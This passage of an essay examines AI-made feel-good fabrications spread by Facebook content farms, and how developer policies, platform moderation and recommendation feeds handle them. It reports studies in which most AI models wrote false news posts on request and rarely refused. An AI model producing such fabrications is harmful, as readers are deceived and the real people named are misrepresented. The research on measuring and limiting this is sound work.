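A false story in a chat window hasn't deceived anyone yet, because the user knows where it came from. The deception starts when a page posts it as news. In *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, Weidinger, Rauh and their colleagues at Google DeepMind (2023) use misinformation to show why testing a model by itself isn't enough. Such a test can show that a model produces false statements, but whether these mislead anybody depends on who uses the model, in what setting, and whether readers can see that AI made the text. The effects on society also depend on factors such as whether fact-checkers are around to respond. The researchers argue that developers need to evaluate the model, how people use it, and its effects on society.

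Most of that information never reaches the model. OpenAI acknowledges that its assistant "rarely knows the user's full situation, intent, downstream use" or what safeguards exist elsewhere. AILuminate has the same limitation because it tests one prompt and one reply at a time, leaving the cumulative effect of many conversations to future versions.

Scale is the hardest thing for a model to detect from a single conversation. A large network can publish thousands of posts in a day, but if an operator requests them one by one, each request looks like something an ordinary fan might type. The developer is better placed to detect the pattern because it can review all of an account's requests.

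Uncertainty about how a text will be used can't explain why MLCommons and Meta left out flattery, because they gave defamation a category despite the same uncertainty. An invented affair harms nobody until someone publishes it, and a novelist might have a good use for one. The two organizations evidently thought they could judge a request without knowing what would happen to the text.

A developer could reply that a single defamatory article can ruin someone's life, while a single invented kindness has very little effect and matters only in large numbers. That is a reasonable argument for treating the two differently, and it would make scale more important for feel-good stories than for insults. The argument is strongest for the woman with the home-made birthday cake and less convincing for the dog story, where a single post about a party leader was very popular.

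### What OpenAI forbids on paper

OpenAI's rules for its customers are much broader than the lists behind the filters. Its *Usage policies* (2026), which took effect on 20 November, forbid any use of its services for "deceit, fraud, scams, spam, or impersonation", with no exception for deceit that makes people feel good. They also forbid using a person's likeness without consent where this "could confuse authenticity", and specifically mention photorealistic images.

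Suppose that an operator had made the Farage dog post with OpenAI's tools. The caption would count as deceit, the picture would break the rule on likeness, and the same operator's hundreds of similar posts would probably count as spam. (The Farage pictures with known watermarks came from Google's tools, so OpenAI's rules are only a yardstick here.)

It is less clear whether the post would also break OpenAI's ban on political campaigning. OpenAI still lets campaign staff use its services for certain work, such as drafting a speech that a person will deliver or brainstorming slogans. A page run from Vietnam for advertising money isn't a campaign in any ordinary sense, even if some of its readers say the story will affect how people vote.

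OpenAI's usage policies ban feel-good fabrications, but the ban applies to the customer, who can lose access to the service for breaking it. The *Model Spec* separately covers what the model should do, so a request can break the usage policies and still get an answer. For example, the policies list academic dishonesty alongside deceit and spam, but a student who wants an essay to hand in and a blogger who wants one to publish can type identical requests. A model that refused both would be useless to the blogger.

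In the 2025 *Model Spec*, OpenAI promised not to allow the use of its models for "targeted or scaled" manipulation, which comes close to describing a content farm. But this promise is about what the company will permit, and a model that sees one request at a time can't do much to keep it.

According to its public descriptions, Anthropic relies less on a list of banned topics. It trains its Claude models on a "constitution" of written principles. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of whether models follow their developers' own rules, quotes Anthropic's aim of making them "helpful, honest, and harmless". Those aims can conflict in the case of the news post about Manning, because writing it would help the user and do no obvious harm, but the post would be a lie. Whether a model following these principles would write it depends largely on whether honesty covers only what the model tells its user, or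 also what it writes for the user to tell other people.

Written rules also don't guarantee how a model will behave. OpenAI says its models don't yet fully follow the *Model Spec*, partly because training lags behind the text and partly because no training can cover every situation. Finding out what models do in practice requires asking them for false news and counting the refusals.

### How often models refuse false news

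In one recent test, AI models almost never refused to write posts supporting false claims. *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks* (2026), a study of how false beliefs spread among AI agents, first had ten models write such posts. Claude Sonnet 5 refused 13 of 540 claims (2.4%) and Claude Opus 5 refused three (0.6%). The other eight, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and several open models from the Qwen and Llama families, refused none.

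Those figures may overstate how often the models would comply elsewhere. The models were writing for a simulated social network, which is less worrying than a real Facebook page. The researchers also counted only explicit refusals, so a post full of doubts and warnings would presumably have counted as compliance. Still, the two Claude models refused only 16 times between them, which is hard to explain by the counting method alone.

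Khan and colleagues found that models refused more often. They collected 440 false claims that fact-checkers in eight parts of the world had debunked, and asked GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 to write an article based on each. Native speakers read every reply and marked whether the model had written the article or declined because the claim wasn't factual. Llama wrote 68% of the articles for American claims in English, and 96% or more for claims about many non-Western countries.

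The researchers then turned the claims into templates, much as content farms do, and filled in names and places from 195 countries. Llama wrote 65.6% of the requested English articles about the United States and 65.9% of those about Britain, compared with 83.3% for Eswatini. The farms that journalists have studied mostly target rich Western countries, where Llama complied least often but still wrote about two-thirds of the false articles.

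These results show that a model can refuse a request because the claim is false, even when the topic isn't on a list of harms. The missing category therefore matters less for the model's own behaviour than for a separate classifier. The models in this test are fairly old, though; OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026. The much newer models in the multi-agent study refused less often, but the two studies used different claims and settings, so this doesn't show that models have become more likely to write false claims over time.

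Khan and colleagues also tried making the system check the facts first. It searched the web, read the five most relevant documents and passed on the request only if they supported the claim. This cut the number of false articles by up to 53%. But the system also rejected many requests for articles about real events, because it treated a lack of confirmation as a sign that the claim was false.

Feel-good stories would be difficult for such a system. A search might well find nothing about Manning buying a shelter, and because he is so famous, the lack of reports would be good evidence that it didn't happen. But a search for a grandfather whose family ignores his wood carvings would also find nothing, whether or not he existed.

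None of these studies compares praise with criticism. Khan and colleagues chose claims that could do harm if they spread, such as reports of a disease outbreak or of a city banning women from driving. Their figures therefore can't confirm the natural guess that models write flattering falsehoods even more readily. The multi-agent study is also poorly suited to detecting a difference, because eight of its models refused nothing and so couldn't have complied more often.

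A fair comparison would keep the person, format and length the same and change only the deed. Researchers could ask for one news post in which Manning buys a dog shelter and another in which he has it demolished, repeat this with many names, and count the refusals for each version. If models refused the demolition more often, the most likely reason would be that it falls under defamation. If they refused both versions equally rarely, the problem would be false news in general, whether flattering or not.

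Khan and colleagues tested only text, as did the study of headlines. For pictures, the evidence is mostly the fakes themselves, such as the Farage image with the Gemini logo. These fakes can't show how many similar requests the tools refused, because a refused request produces no picture to post on Facebook.

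## Why platform moderation leaves them up

Meta's *Community Standards* apply to AI-generated posts as they do to any others. But most of the rules about content concern harm to somebody, and the story of Farage's 47 dogs doesn't insult, threaten or rob anyone. A reviewer who saw only the post would probably have to leave it up, even knowing that it was false. The rules most likely to get it removed cover who runs the page, how they post and whether they present the page as British when it isn't.

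### Rules about the post

A reviewer can easily rule out hate and violence by reading the dog post's caption. Meta's *Hateful Conduct* standard covers direct attacks on people over characteristics such as race, religion or disability, and the post attacks nobody. The post doesn't threaten anyone's physical safety either.

Under Meta's *Misinformation* standard, a post has to be dangerous as well as false. Meta removes false claims that are likely to contribute directly to imminent violence or physical harm, including harmful health claims, and falsehoods that interfere with voting or a census. The voting examples include wrong polling dates and false reports about whether a candidate is running. A story about a party leader's kindness might win him votes, as one commenter predicted, but it doesn't stop anyone from voting. Even a reviewer who proved that Farage hadn't bought a kennel would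 have no grounds for removing the post.

This makes one of Meta's explanations puzzling. When Meta removed the last six pages that Full Fact had found, it cited "harmful misinformation" as well as inauthentic behaviour. Other posts on those pages may have counted as harmful, or the phrase may be a stock reply. Meta didn't say which page had broken which rule.

Impersonation is less clear-cut. Meta's *Authentic Identity Representation* standard bans accounts and pages that impersonate someone by using their image, name or likeness "with the aim to deceive others". A literal reading could cover a fake photograph of Farage. But the caption describes him in the third person, so most reviewers would probably conclude that the page wasn't pretending to be him. They would need to check its name and profile, because the same post on a page called "Nigel Farage Official" could count as impersonation.

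The aims of Meta's *Fraud, Scams, and Deceptive Practices* standard include fighting deception used "to drive engagement", but the offences it lists are narrower and mostly involve money, goods, documents or personal data. The closest is charity fraud, which requires a request for donations. If the caption had asked readers to help feed the 47 dogs, a reviewer could have removed it, but in this story Farage pays for everything. The reviewer would still need to check whether any links lead to a request for money.

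### Rules about the page

Meta's *Spam* standard begins by banning content "designed to deceive, mislead, or overwhelm users in order to artificially increase viewership", which describes the dog post almost perfectly. But the detailed prohibitions mostly cover conduct, such as posting at very high frequency, buying pages or followers, and using misleading links. A link to a longer version of the dog story takes users to what they were promised, while a link that shows one web address and automatically opens another, like the one Duke followed, looks like a breach.

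The standard doesn't specify how many posts count as "very high". Even 3,919 posts in a day, spread over the 340 pages that Lavigne and colleagues traced, averages fewer than 12 per page. A busy local newspaper might post as often. The volume becomes obvious only when someone works out that the pages belong together. Meta can also restrict less active accounts if they post repetitive content, but to recognize the repetition, a reviewer would have to know that the same story has also been told about Peyton Manning.

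The best fit is Meta's *Inauthentic behaviour* standard, which applies regardless of a post's content. It bans using inauthentic accounts and pages to deceive people about the identity or origin of whoever they represent. A page called "Britain Awakens" with managers in Vietnam seems to do that. To confirm this, a reviewer would need to know who the managers are, whether their accounts are genuine and what other pages they run, none of which appears in the post. An operator could also argue that Facebook shows the managers' countries to anyone who looks.

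Meta has changed this rule in ways that could help and hurt content farms. An earlier wording, included in the American edition of Meta's *Inauthentic Behavior*, expressly banned foreign operators from using inauthentic accounts to "falsely represent a domestic or local voice". That clause would have fitted the Farage pages well, but Meta has since removed it. However, Meta has broadened its definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, the most serious form. The definition used to require that the operators mainly wanted to manipulate public debate, which a business seeking advertising money could deny. Now false identities and attempts to evade detection or appear authentic are enough. If such a network is in a different country from its audience, Meta calls it foreign interference, whatever its motive.

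Meta has a similar rule for adverts, which forbids advertisers to use inauthentic accounts to deceive people about the origin or purpose of their content. The pages that Full Fact investigated still ran more than 60 adverts in Britain. Someone checking one would typically have seen a picture of Farage and an invitation to press a button, with no sign of the invented stories on the page behind it.

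### The fake Haifa video

The Oversight Board, which Meta set up to review its moderation decisions, has examined a case in which rules about conduct caught a page that rules about content had missed. In June 2025, two days into the war between Israel and Iran, a supposed news page with 161,000 followers posted an AI-generated video of ruined buildings in Haifa. The person who posted the video was in the Philippines.

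Six users reported the video nine times in total, but Meta's automated systems never prioritised it for human review, according to the Oversight Board. Another system sent it to outside fact-checkers on the first day, but none reviewed it. It drew over 700,000 views. When the Board took up the case, Meta said the video hadn't broken the misinformation rule because it didn't contribute directly to a risk of imminent physical harm.

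The Board then asked who was behind the page. Meta investigated and disabled three administrators' accounts, one for misrepresenting its owner's identity, one because its owner already had a disabled account, and one for artificially boosting engagement. That removed both the page and the video. The Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* notes that, until then, the page had been eligible to earn money through Facebook's Stars programme.

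This is only one case, and the Board chose it partly because it raised wider issues. But the video was alarming, popular and about a war for which Meta had activated its crisis procedures. A cheerful story about dogs would probably attract even less attention from moderators.

### AI labels

A label leaves a post up but can tell readers how the picture was made. Meta requires users to disclose realistic AI video and audio, but not still images. Facebook automatically labels images "AI Info" if it detects provenance data in the file. At the time of the Haifa decision, in March 2026, it couldn't do this for video. An operator who uploads a still picture as a silent video, as some of the Colbert pages did, may therefore have to disclose the use of AI but avoid the automatic check.

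Meta can also apply a "High Risk" label to realistic fakes that are particularly likely to deceive the public "on a matter of public importance". Only its in-house policy teams can apply the label, after someone refers the post to them. They would have to decide whether a party leader's treatment of dogs is a matter of public importance, which might depend on how close the next election is.

The European Fact-Checking Standards Network (EFCSN, 2026) argues that this threshold is too high. It wants a label on any content that poses a reasonable risk of misleading a significant part of the public. The dog post would probably meet that test. But neither of Meta's labels automatically reduces how widely a post spreads.

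### Why few people complain

Moderators often depend on users to report posts, and feel-good stories give people little reason to report them. Readers who believe the dog story are pleased by it. Many of those who don't believe it say so in the comments, which is easier than reporting it.

The people in the stories have less reason to object than the victims of hostile fakes. A politician who complained publicly about the dog story, for example, would have to tell voters that he hadn't saved the dogs. Even so, some people have disputed the stories. Duke describes how Micky Dolenz asked fans to report the pages' stories to Meta after they repeatedly claimed, falsely, that he was in hospital. Rishi Sunak's office told Full Fact that a post about him recovering from a medical procedure was "not factual", and Reform UK said that, as far as it knew, the claims about its politicians were false.

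Defamation law, like the AI developers' defamation categories, does not cover fabrications that are harmless to a person's reputation. In England and Wales, the Defamation Act 2013 requires that a statement has caused, or is likely to cause, serious harm to the claimant's reputation. American law also requires damage to reputation.

Other laws sometimes cover flattering lies. In *Spahn v. Julian Messner* (1967), New York's highest court ruled for the baseball pitcher Warren Spahn, who had used the state's privacy law rather than defamation law to sue over an admiring biography full of invented dialogue. Spahn knew who had published the book, but someone who wanted to sue over the dog post would first have to find out who ran the page, and then probably pursue them in another country.

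### How fact-checkers choose

Fact-checkers can act without a complaint, but there are far more claims than they can check. The International Fact-Checking Network, whose members include many of Meta's partners, asks members in its code to select claims mainly for their reach and importance. Meta says its partners outside the United States review the "most viral" content. The dog post does well on reach, with 40,000 reactions, but it has to compete with false cures and fake war footage on importance.

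Fact-checkers reviewed several of the Farage stories, so they don't dismiss this material as trivial. Full Fact has worked in Meta's programme since 2019 and is paid according to how much checking it does. The larger problem is capacity. According to the Oversight Board, Meta regularly flags more possible misinformation than fact-checkers can review, and only some of Meta's systems reduce a post's reach while it waits.

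Swapping the names in a story makes more work for fact-checkers, because Facebook extends their rating of a post only to identical and nearly identical copies. The Board suspected that this was why the Haifa video was missed, although the news agency AFP had already debunked a very similar video from TikTok. A story that replaces Farage with Sunak and uses a new picture has even less in common with the original, which probably explains why BBC Wales kept finding copies without warnings.

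Meta announced on 7 January 2025 that it would end its fact-checking programme in the United States, and closed it at the beginning of April, according to heise online's *Meta extends "Community Notes" test to include ratings and notifications*. Lead Stories, one of the former partners, kept checking and had published more than 50 articles on the Vietnamese pages by late October. But Facebook no longer used its findings to put warnings on posts or slow their spread.

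Duke, who edits Lead Stories, says the hoaxes have spread at "epidemic-level speed" since Meta ended its American fact-checking programme. The timing fits, but Lead Stories lost work because of that decision, and AI tools were improving during the same months. In the Netherlands, where the decision didn't apply, operators added almost three times as many pages in 2025 as in 2024. Ending the programme may well have helped the farms, but it can't explain all of their growth.

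Fact-checking elsewhere also looks less secure. The Oversight Board's *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes* (2026) cites media reports that Meta renewed its foreign fact-checking contracts for 2026 with reduced funding. According to Meta's *Community Notes*, the company is also testing Community Notes in 16 Latin American countries and plans to move away from fact-checkers there if it fully launches the system.

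### How Community Notes selects posts

With Community Notes, volunteers decide which posts need correcting. Meta initially required contributors in the United States to be over 18 and to have had a Facebook, Instagram or Threads account for more than six months. Its algorithm uses contributors' past ratings to check whether the people who find a note helpful usually disagree with each other. The Oversight Board says Meta built the algorithm from the open-source code of the social network X.

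Few notes pass this test. Engadget's *Meta tests letting anyone rate Community Notes* reported that by September 2025, more than 70,000 contributors had written over 15,000 notes and Meta had published 6% of them, or roughly 900. The network that Lavigne and colleagues studied published over four times that many posts in a single day. Meta was also starting to let any user request a note, so the numbers may have increased since then.

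Pleasant falsehoods may well attract fewer notes, but this is an inference. Volunteers presumably write notes on posts that annoy or worry them, and a fan page mostly reaches fans. Farage's supporters would have a reason to correct a made-up insult to him, but the dog story pleases them, and his opponents may never see it.

Once somebody has written a note, though, it could be more likely to be published if the story is a feel-good one. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue, a research group, told the Oversight Board that notes tend to appear on "soft" or low-stakes content because agreement is harder to reach on divisive subjects. Farage's supporters and opponents might easily agree that he never bought a dog shelter. To find out which effect is stronger, researchers would need to compare how often positive and negative false posts receive notes, and how often those notes are published.

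Meta describes Community Notes as separate from moderation and not a replacement for it. *Community Notes PAO*, Meta's reply to the Board, says the company will still remove falsehoods that risk imminent physical harm or interfere with politics. The dog post does neither, so its outcome depends on volunteers in countries with notes and on fact-checkers elsewhere.

### Removals so far

Many of the known removals came after outsiders pointed Meta to the pages. BBC Wales and Full Fact did so for the Farage pages, and Meta removed the Haifa page in response to the Oversight Board's questions. Meta also removed most of the hoax pages that Silverman identified for ProPublica.

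That record probably makes Meta look slower than it is, because journalists mostly find pages that are still online, and hardly anyone will write about a new page that Meta deletes within a week. Meta does remove some kinds of deceptive account in large numbers, including more than 20 million in 2025 that impersonated large content creators. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* describes spammers as people who build audiences, typically for money, which fits these operators. But its data cover spam as a whole and don't measure how many feel-good pages Meta catches.

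Still, Meta had much of the information it needed to find the Farage pages, because Facebook recorded where the managers were and sold the pages their adverts. The Board made a similar criticism of Meta in the Haifa case, saying the company had missed clear signs of engagement abuse until the Board asked about them.

### Rules on copied and AI-made content

Since 2025, Meta has also tried to reduce what low-quality pages earn. That April, it said accounts would lose monetisation if they used long, distracting captions unrelated to their content (Tubefilter, 2025). The dog caption is long, but it matches the picture.

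Facebook's next update, which Social Media Today dates to July 2025, penalised accounts that repeatedly reused other people's videos, photos or text without meaningful changes, according to The Keyword's *Facebook rolls out new measures to limit unoriginal content*. Meta's *Rewarding Original Creators on Facebook* (2026) then set out what counts as original, including anything "filmed or produced directly" by a page's owner. Copies with minor edits get less reach, and accounts that mainly post them can lose the right to earn money.

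These rules may unintentionally favour AI. For its 2019 story, the page "I love dogs" had to use a borrowed photograph that Facebook could now treat as unoriginal. A page that uses AI to generate a picture of a dog has arguably produced the picture itself. Meta's announcement doesn't mention AI, and Tubefilter (2026) points out that Facebook hasn't specifically classed AI-generated content as spam or low quality. Even reusing a story may be allowed, because the rule covers minor edits to "another creator's post", and an operator who replaces Manning with Farage may be editing their own.

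YouTube's approach fits content farms better. In July 2025, it renamed its "repetitious content" policy "inauthentic content" and clarified that it covers mass-produced videos. A channel can break the policy without copying anyone else. Channels that do so lose a share of advertising revenue, but their videos can stay up. YouTube also requires creators to disclose realistic AI-made video, and TikTok's labelling rule covers realistic images too. These rules depend on honest uploaders or reliable detection, and someone who fakes a rescue for money is unlikely to disclose it.

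The Oversight Board asked Meta to create a separate, more comprehensive standard for AI-generated content, covering labels, disclosure and provenance. Meta declined in May 2026, according to the Board's co-chair, Mansour, in *Meta Should Move Faster and Bolder on AI Content*. Čejková (2026) sees a broader move in Meta's standards away from removing such content and towards labelling it and leaving users to judge, in *Meta’s Shifting Response to AI‑Generated Misinformation*.

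### The case for a harm threshold

Meta has serious reasons for not banning every falsehood. It can describe the violent images or hateful remarks that it prohibits, but it can't list every false statement in advance. Facts change, people repeat false things they believe, and Meta doesn't have "perfect access to information". Some false statements are also harmless. One of Meta's examples is "My husband just won Husband of the Year", a flattering claim that moderators have no reason to remove.

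Moderators' time is limited too. Meta says it has over 15,000 reviewers, while heise online reports that 3.43 billion people used at least one of its apps in March 2025. That is almost 230,000 users for each reviewer. With so few reviewers, it makes sense to deal with threats before feel-good stories about dogs.

Free expression is another reason for restraint. Mansour criticises Meta for moving too slowly, but also says that the fact that a post is AI-generated or misleading doesn't by itself justify restricting it. If Meta removed false praise of politicians, it would have to decide which praise was false. The dog story would be easy to judge, but whether an MP had saved the local hospital could be a matter of opinion.

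These are good reasons not to ban falsehood in general, but much weaker reasons not to investigate the pages. Meta can establish that people in Vietnam run "Britain Awakens" without deciding whether its claims about Farage's dogs are true. But such investigations take time and can go wrong. As Duke points out, a legitimate fan page could be run from anywhere in the world. Elton John presumably has fans in Vietnam, and a system that relied too heavily on location would take down their pages too.

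## How recommendation feeds spread them

Few readers of the story about Farage's 47 dogs probably went looking for it. Facebook put it in their feeds because its software predicted that they would react to it, and that prediction depends very little on whether Farage bought a dog shelter.

### How Facebook ranks a post

The Facebook feed mixes posts from friends, groups and pages that a user has chosen with recommended posts from elsewhere. According to Meta's *Facebook Feed AI system*, Facebook first gathers every new post the user could see from the chosen sources, and a small, fast model cuts these to about 500. Facebook then draws on more than 100 prediction models to estimate whether the user would click on each post, comment on it, share it, or keep looking at it instead of scrolling past. It combines the estimates into a relevance score, puts the posts in order, and adds recommended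 posts and adverts.

The estimates depend on past behaviour, both the user's and everyone else's. One signal is the number of clicks, likes and comments on a post divided by the number of times people have seen it. This makes a fan page a good place to launch a fabrication. If Farage's admirers see the dog story first and many of them press "love", the ratio goes up, and so do the estimates for other people. Page owners therefore also have a reason to use bots to raise the ratio.

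Recommended posts go through a similar process. Meta's *Facebook Feed Recommendations AI system* lists signals for predicting a "like", including how many posts on the same topic the user has liked in the past 30 days and how often people who see the creator's posts like them. Someone who has liked a few pictures of rescued dogs is therefore more likely to be shown another, even from a page they have never heard of.

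Truth plays a small part in how feeds rank posts. Facebook's signals include whether one of its fact-checking partners has rated a post false, and it tries to predict which posts are "problematic" and show them to fewer people. But fact-checkers can't rate every story. Facebook also surveys users about whether posts were worth their time, which corrects for some clickbait. The surveys probably do little against the dog story, because people who believe it may well be glad they read it.

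Comments also help a post spread. The predictions Meta says it uses most include whether a user will interact with a post and how many more comments or replies that interaction would bring. None of these predictions concerns what the comments say. Going by Meta's description, Facebook would treat both "God bless this man" and "this is AI" as signs of interest.

Merril and Oremus (2021), in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'*, reported from internal documents that in 2017 Facebook began treating each emoji reaction as worth five likes. A staff member warned that this could favour controversial posts. According to The Week's *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*, Facebook's data scientists found that posts with many "angry" reactions were more likely to contain misinformation and low-quality news. The company eventually cut the value of "angry" to zero and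 made "love" and "sad" worth two likes each.

Under those weights, a "love" reaction counted for as much as two likes, and an "angry" one counted for nothing. By holding back infuriating falsehoods, the change left comforting ones with an advantage. The weights date from 2021, though, and Facebook changes its ranking often. Angry people also comment and share, so an infuriating post could still do well.

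### Posts from pages that users don't follow

A content farm's page starts with few followers, so it gains a lot when Facebook recommends its posts to strangers. Meta calls these recommended posts "unconnected posts". They made up about 8% of feed views in the United States in 2021, when Meta began publishing the figure, and 10.7% by the last quarter of that year, as The Cryptonomist reported. In 2023 the share reached 24%. According to Meta's *Widely Viewed Content Report* (2026), it was 39.0% in the first quarter of 2026 and 36.6% in the second.

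The trend is large enough to be credible despite some doubts about the figures. Meta warns in the companion guide to its *Widely Viewed Content Report* that comparisons over time may be imperfect because its methods change. It also counts a "view" once a post has filled half the screen for a quarter of a second. Most recommended posts presumably have nothing to do with content farms. The figures show how much of the feed is open to pages that users didn't choose to follow, but not how much of it comes from content farms.

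The recommended posts people see almost never contain a link. In the second quarter of 2026, recommended posts with an outside link accounted for 0.2% of all feed views, while those without one accounted for 36.5%. Meta doesn't count links in the comments, where many operators put theirs. Operators may have learned that a post with a link in the caption reaches fewer people, although people may also share fewer links than they used to.

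Speed probably also helps these fabrications spread. Meta's *2026* (2026), an account of what AI has done for its business, credits changes to ranking with a 7% rise in views of ordinary feed and video posts in the last quarter of 2025. By then Facebook was also showing over 25% more same-day Reels, its short videos, than in the previous quarter. This benefits operators who can turn the morning's news into 50 stories within a few hours.

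Some AI-made posts have been among the most viewed on Facebook. *Is 'AI slop' breaking the internet?*, in The Week, cites a count by The Times, which judged that four of the 20 most-viewed Facebook posts in the United States in autumn 2024 were obviously made by AI. The Times counted two that summer and none before that, though a study of 125 Facebook pages had already found one in the top 20 for late 2023. Meta's most-viewed lists for 2026 don't mark which posts were made by AI.

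These lists are a poor guide to content farms. The most popular post in the second quarter of 2026 reached 38.9 million accounts, but the top 20 posts together made up only about 0.03% of views. A network that publishes hundreds of thousands of posts can reach many people without any of its posts appearing on them.

### What Facebook does about AI slop

Facebook's stated approach in 2025 was to rank AI slop the same way as content made by people. Li and Banks (2026), in *Defective, Amplified, Contested*, cite an interview in which Jagjit Chawla, a vice president of product at Facebook, described this approach. If users like and share AI slop, the system counts that as interest, and users who aren't interested can press "Not interested". The system may now respond to these signals faster, since ETCentric's *Meta Updates Recommendation Algorithm for Facebook Reels* reports that Facebook upgraded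 it to learn users' interests more quickly.

This policy is reasonable in that some people enjoy AI pictures, and Facebook would otherwise have to decide which ones are bad enough to hide. But the policy relies on users to recognise what they are reacting to. Someone who presses "love" on the dog story does so because they approve of a rescue, and Facebook can only record an interest in similar posts.

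Li and Banks studied how users understand slop by analysing 516 Reddit posts and comments that used the term "AI slop", written between January 2023 and October 2025. Many users complained that platforms kept showing them slop against their wishes, and some had pressed "not interested" hundreds of times without much effect. Others admitted to enjoying it. Li and Banks therefore define slop partly by this disagreement, as "audience-contested" content that has built-in defects and that platforms help to spread.

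Li and Banks coded 108 user complaints about visual flaws, such as merged bodies and misspelt signs, and 92 about immoral content, such as cruelty to animals. Only 39 concerned falsehood. A tidy picture of a politician with a happy dog has neither of the two most common faults, so many people might not consider it slop. Redditors who discuss AI slop by name are also likely to be better at spotting it than the average Facebook user.

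Meta has since moved away from equal treatment. On 2 December 2026, it announced that Facebook would stop recommending realistic AI-generated posts that their creators hadn't labelled. Creators can regain eligibility by adding the label or asking for a review, but repeat offenders face restrictions on their whole page (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook expands AI disclosures*). The requirement covers still images, video and audio, according to Harrison Dupré (2026, *Meta Signals Major Shift Against the Unlabeled AI-Generated Content*).

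This could hurt the farms, which depend on recommendations and rarely disclose anything. But Facebook first has to detect the AI, and Harrison Dupré considers effective enforcement an open question. A page that labels its picture of Farage and the dog as AI can keep the false caption and remain eligible for recommendation.

### AI-made falsehoods on X

The best available comparison of AI-made falsehoods with older kinds uses posts from X, not Facebook. *Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) examined 82,076 posts that had received a Community Note rated helpful between January 2023 and January 2025. The study used Google's AI model Gemma 3 to find posts whose notes described them as AI-generated, which came to 6,024, or 7.33%. It used the same model to assess each post's sentiment, topic, harmfulness and believability from its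 text and pictures. Three trained people checked samples of these assessments and mostly agreed with them, least often on believability.

| Share of posts | AI-generated | Other misleading posts |
|---|---|---|
| Positive sentiment | 12.37% | 10.07% |
| Negative sentiment | 60.56% | 72.25% |
| Low harm | 38.13% | 27.61% |
| Low believability | 76.83% | 61.50% |
| About entertainment | 18.73% | 9.89% |
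| About politics | 38.78% | 46.94% |
| About health | 3.80% | 11.22% |

The AI-generated posts were lighter overall, but most were still negative. The share of positive posts differed by only about two percentage points. The sample contains roughly 750 positive AI-generated posts and 7,700 other positive posts, so people were spreading many cheerful falsehoods on X without AI.

AI-generated posts also spread further. On average they received 16.90% more reposts, 47.82% more likes and 40.19% more impressions (the number of times X displayed them). Other differences could explain some of this. For example, 87% of the AI-generated posts included a picture or video, compared with 70% of the others, and posts with pictures get more reposts whoever makes them. Drolsbach and colleagues therefore used a regression, a statistical model that estimates the effect of one factor while holding others constant.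 They controlled for sentiment, topic, harmfulness, believability, media type, month, and account features such as follower count and age.

The model predicts the logarithm of a post's expected number of reposts:

log(expected reposts) = 0.148 × AI + the contributions of the other factors

Here AI is 1 for an AI-generated post and 0 for any other. Adding 0.148 to a logarithm multiplies the original number by *e*^0.148, where *e* is about 2.718, which comes to about 1.16. So if an ordinary misleading post would get 1,000 reposts, an otherwise similar AI-generated one would get about 1,160, or 16% more. The same calculation gives about 19% more likes and 12% more impressions.

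The sentiment coefficients, which are more relevant to feel-good posts, are 0.135 for positive posts and 0.235 for negative ones, both relative to neutral posts. If a neutral post got 1,000 reposts, a similar positive one would get about 1,145 and a similar negative one about 1,265. Negative posts also got about 12% more likes than neutral ones, while positive posts had no clear advantage in likes.

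The model controls for sentiment, so the slightly more cheerful tone of AI-generated posts can't explain their 16% advantage. Drolsbach and colleagues suggest emotional appeal, realism and novelty as possible causes but didn't test them. Higher believability wasn't associated with more engagement either. Posts of medium believability got fewer reposts and likes than those of low believability, perhaps because many of the least believable posts were jokes, which can be positive and false without being feel-good fabrications.

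The sample also leaves out every post that nobody flagged and every post whose notes never won enough support. If readers are less inclined to correct a pleasant story, positive posts are more common on X than the table indicates. The posts in the sample were popular, averaging around two million impressions each. The typical content-farm post on Facebook gets far less attention, and what helps an already popular post on X may not help a content-farm post get noticed.

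### Positive feeling or strong feeling

Earlier research gives some support to the idea that people share good news. *What Makes Online Content Viral?* (2012), by the marketing researchers Jonah Berger and Katherine Milkman, examined almost 7,000 New York Times articles and found that positive ones were more likely than negative ones to make the newspaper's most-emailed list. But the specific emotion mattered more. A typical increase in positivity (one standard deviation) raised an article's odds of making the list by 13%, while the same increase in awe raised them by 30% and in anger by 34%. Sadness lowered them. Berger and Milkman attribute these differences to arousal, the degree to which a feeling stirs people to act, which is high for awe and anger but usually low for sadness.

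*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) used experiments by Upworthy, an American website known for uplifting stories, which had randomly shown readers different headlines for the same article. Across about 105,000 headlines, each additional negative word raised the click rate by 2.3%, and positive words lowered it. Because readers were assigned headlines at random, this is stronger evidence of cause and effect than Berger and Milkman's observations or the X study. It also counts against the idea that positivity sells, even among Upworthy's readers.

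The two findings may be compatible because they concern different acts. People click in private, often out of curiosity, but emailing an article tells a friend something about the sender. People might read about a disaster but forward the story about a kind stranger. That would help feel-good posts, which depend on readers reacting in public.

Newer work on sharing, however, makes this explanation look less complete. In *Negative online news articles are shared more to social media* (2024), Watson and colleagues looked at about 95,000 articles from four British and American news sites and found that users were 1.91 times as likely to share links to negative ones. Ranking can also favour negative content. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), Milli and colleagues compared Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one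 and found that the engagement-based feed amplified emotionally charged posts and hostility towards political opponents.

Strong feeling seems to spread posts more reliably than positive feeling does. Positive posts spread more than neutral ones on X, and awe-inspiring articles did well in the New York Times, but no study in this group since Berger and Milkman's gives positive material an advantage over negative. Arousal alone doesn't explain the results at Upworthy, where words expressing sadness attracted clicks and words expressing joy put readers off. All of this research concerns news or posts on X. Facebook may have favored uplifting material more, because it gave extra weight to "love" reactions.

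The most successful feel-good fabrications mix distress with pleasant feelings. In the dog story, the shelter is days from losing its dogs when the hero arrives. The Texas stories depend on a flood, and the auction story depends on the death of the girl's mother. Readers feel alarm or pity first, then relief and admiration, so the story can draw on several strong feelings and still end with something to "love".

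## Why readers believe and share them

People can press "love" on the story of Farage's 47 dogs without believing it, but many probably do believe it. Psychologists have several explanations for why people accept false stories, some with much better evidence than others. One well-known finding, that bad news sounds truer than good news, seems to suggest that readers should be more skeptical of happy stories.

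### The assumption of honesty

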